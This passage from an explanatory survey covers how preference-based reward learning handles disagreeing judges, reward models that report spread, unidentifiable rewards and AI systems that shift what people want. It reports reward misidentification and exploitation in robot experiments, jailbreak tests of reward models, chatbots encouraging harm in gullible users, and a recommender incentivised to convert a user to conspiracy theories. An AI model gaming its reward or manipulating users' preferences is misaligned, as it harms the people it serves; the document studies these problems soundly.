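Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model still ranks options by average benefit when people disagree, as long as their differences act like the same random noise on every option. But they also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the answers would be the same if the minority preferred B by 1 unit instead of 10.

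One option is to ask people how much they care. Fitting a reward to their numerical ratings recovers the average benefit if people use the scale in the same way, but they often do not. Average benefit is also a debatable goal because it can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous.

### Other ways to combine answers

Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, offers alternatives to Borda count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory to decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine the answers.

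Nash learning from human feedback drops the single reward and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the colour example it would choose blue. Preferences can also form a cycle, in which one majority prefers red to green, another prefers green to blue, and another prefers blue to red. No set of scores can represent a cycle, but Nash learning can handle one by choosing at random among the options. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, under general preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of judges grows.

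*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares Nash learning and Borda count by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of the rule's choice. This ratio depends on β, which is higher when people more reliably choose what benefits them more. For large β, the ratio is about β/2 for Nash learning and at least about β for Borda count. At β = 20, the best choice could therefore be about 10 times as good as Nash learning's and at least about 20 times as good as Borda count's. Neither rule helps the 40 people who prefer B, because A wins under both.

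Other researchers keep the reward model and change how they fit it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard fit can rank A below B even if every judge prefers A. The standard fit can also contradict a ranking that majorities support on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that giving comparisons different weights can prevent both failures. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), changing the weights can also protect the result against near-copies.

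A company might instead train separate models for different groups. If the 60 people get A and the 40 get B, the average benefit is 4.6 units, more than either option gives alone. This works for a chatbot, which can answer each user differently, but not for cars on a highway ramp, which all share the same traffic. Separate models also need information about who belongs to which group, which a system can misuse, as when chatbots encouraged harm only in gullible users.

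For shared outcomes, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size. In the example, that could mean choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average benefit of about 2 units.

Casper and colleagues' classification still holds here, because no rule can satisfy groups whose demands conflict. But developers can now at least choose a rule knowingly instead of using Borda count by default. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore treats alignment partly as a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

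### Reward models that report disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each option one score, which hides whether people agreed about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give a range of scores instead. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each option, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If people disagree strongly about an option, a large spread fits their answers best.

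Researchers tested the method on a public set of chatbot comparisons. Half of the judges had picked the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, but the reward model's training data did not show which criterion each judge had used. The researchers then had the model score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A reward model that scores the harmful answer higher would train a chatbot to give that answer.

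| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of score levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is near the bottom of the predicted range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other cannot score well. The caution is essential, because both new models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used the models' average scores instead.

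The models' scores could also be used to detect the problem. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in the average-and-spread model's scores when it learned from the mixed data, compared with 89% when it learned from helpfulness judgements alone and 77% from harmlessness judgements alone. A low share would warn a team that its judges were applying different standards, though the team would still have to find out what those standards were. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so over-optimisation could still weaken the benefit. Comparisons alone are still not enough, in general, for a model to learn how strongly each side feels.

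### When several rewards fit the same answers

Suppose people have compared thousands of clips from ramps without traffic lights, and have always preferred cars that merge over cars that stop. Every answer fits a reward that penalises a car for stopping when it is free to go, but also fits one that penalises any stop on a ramp. On a ramp with a red light, the second reward would teach the car to drive through the light.

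*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that preference feedback leaves part of the reward unknown even with unlimited data. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward except for a form of safe reward shaping and its values in situations that the system can never reach. Neither matters while the environment stays the same. But if the environment changes so that the system can reach very different situations, the learned reward in those situations depends mostly on how the reward model happens to generalise.

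Judges who never make mistakes reveal less than judges whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. A correct ranking of arriving, staying parked and crashing does not show how much risk of a crash is acceptable for the sake of arriving. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, so the rate of mistakes shows the size of the gap between them, but real mistakes may not follow this pattern.

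Real datasets are finite, and a reward model can fail well before it reaches these theoretical limits. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, using a program to judge the comparisons.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success with the learned reward | With the true reward |
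|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not the policy training. In nearly all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. These clips fit both a reward for keeping the spoon close to the mouth and a reward for moving it as far back as possible, and the reward model learned the second. That reward scores a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth above one at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

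The target-reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast because speed was weakly correlated with success in the training clips. This robot did much better when the researchers removed inputs irrelevant to the task, such as joint speeds. Removing inputs did not fix the feeding robot, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had used it wrongly. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model improved greatly once it received a direct signal that a scratch had succeeded. A penalty for departing from familiar behaviour made matters worse because the robot exploited that too.

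A few clips of the spoon behind the patient's head would probably have corrected the reward, but more clips of ordinary feeding would not. Tien and colleagues therefore recommend asking people about new behaviour as training proceeds, which reward repair does in each round. This now looks like the most tractable of the problems Casper and colleagues called fundamental, at least while a system stays in the environment where people judged it. People need to make new comparisons each time the system moves to new conditions.

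A correct reward does not guarantee that a system will learn the intended behavior. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Systems with the correct reward could still learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

### When the system changes what people want

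All these methods assume that people's preferences stay the same while the system learns to satisfy them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when those preferences change.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, and Bob always gives honest feedback. He hates conspiracy theories at first, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. If it gets nothing for leaving him alone, then over ten rounds it gets 800 points for converting him and zero for respecting his original wishes.

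The original Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them. The converted Bob would want them even if he stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the designer has to decide whose judgement counts, and each obvious choice can go wrong:

| Whose judgement counts | Example | Behaviour that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Bob, above | Convert him, because his later approval outweighs his early dislike |
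| The person at the start | Charlie approves of his own unhealthy thinking when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences | Encourage that thinking, even if he would have come to question it |
| The person at the end | Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well | Soothe her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly |

Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained on engagement resemble the first case, and that learning a reward model and then training on it can resemble the second. They examined eight possible definitions of good behaviour. Each one either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

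Forbidding all influence would rule out too much, because teachers and doctors also change what people want. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would approve of that influence.

Making the system plan only a step or two ahead removes some of the incentive, since converting Bob brings no net benefit within two rounds. But Carroll and colleagues found that short planning can create other incentives to influence people. Their argument is mathematical and uses deliberately simple examples, so it does not show how much real systems change people's preferences, but it makes this problem look harder than it did in 2023. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

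Companies could measure some of the influence. A company could keep a random group of users on an older version of its feed for several months, then ask both groups what they want to see. Any difference would be an estimate of how far the new version had changed people's preferences. The company could also ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome, to help judge whether that influence was acceptable.
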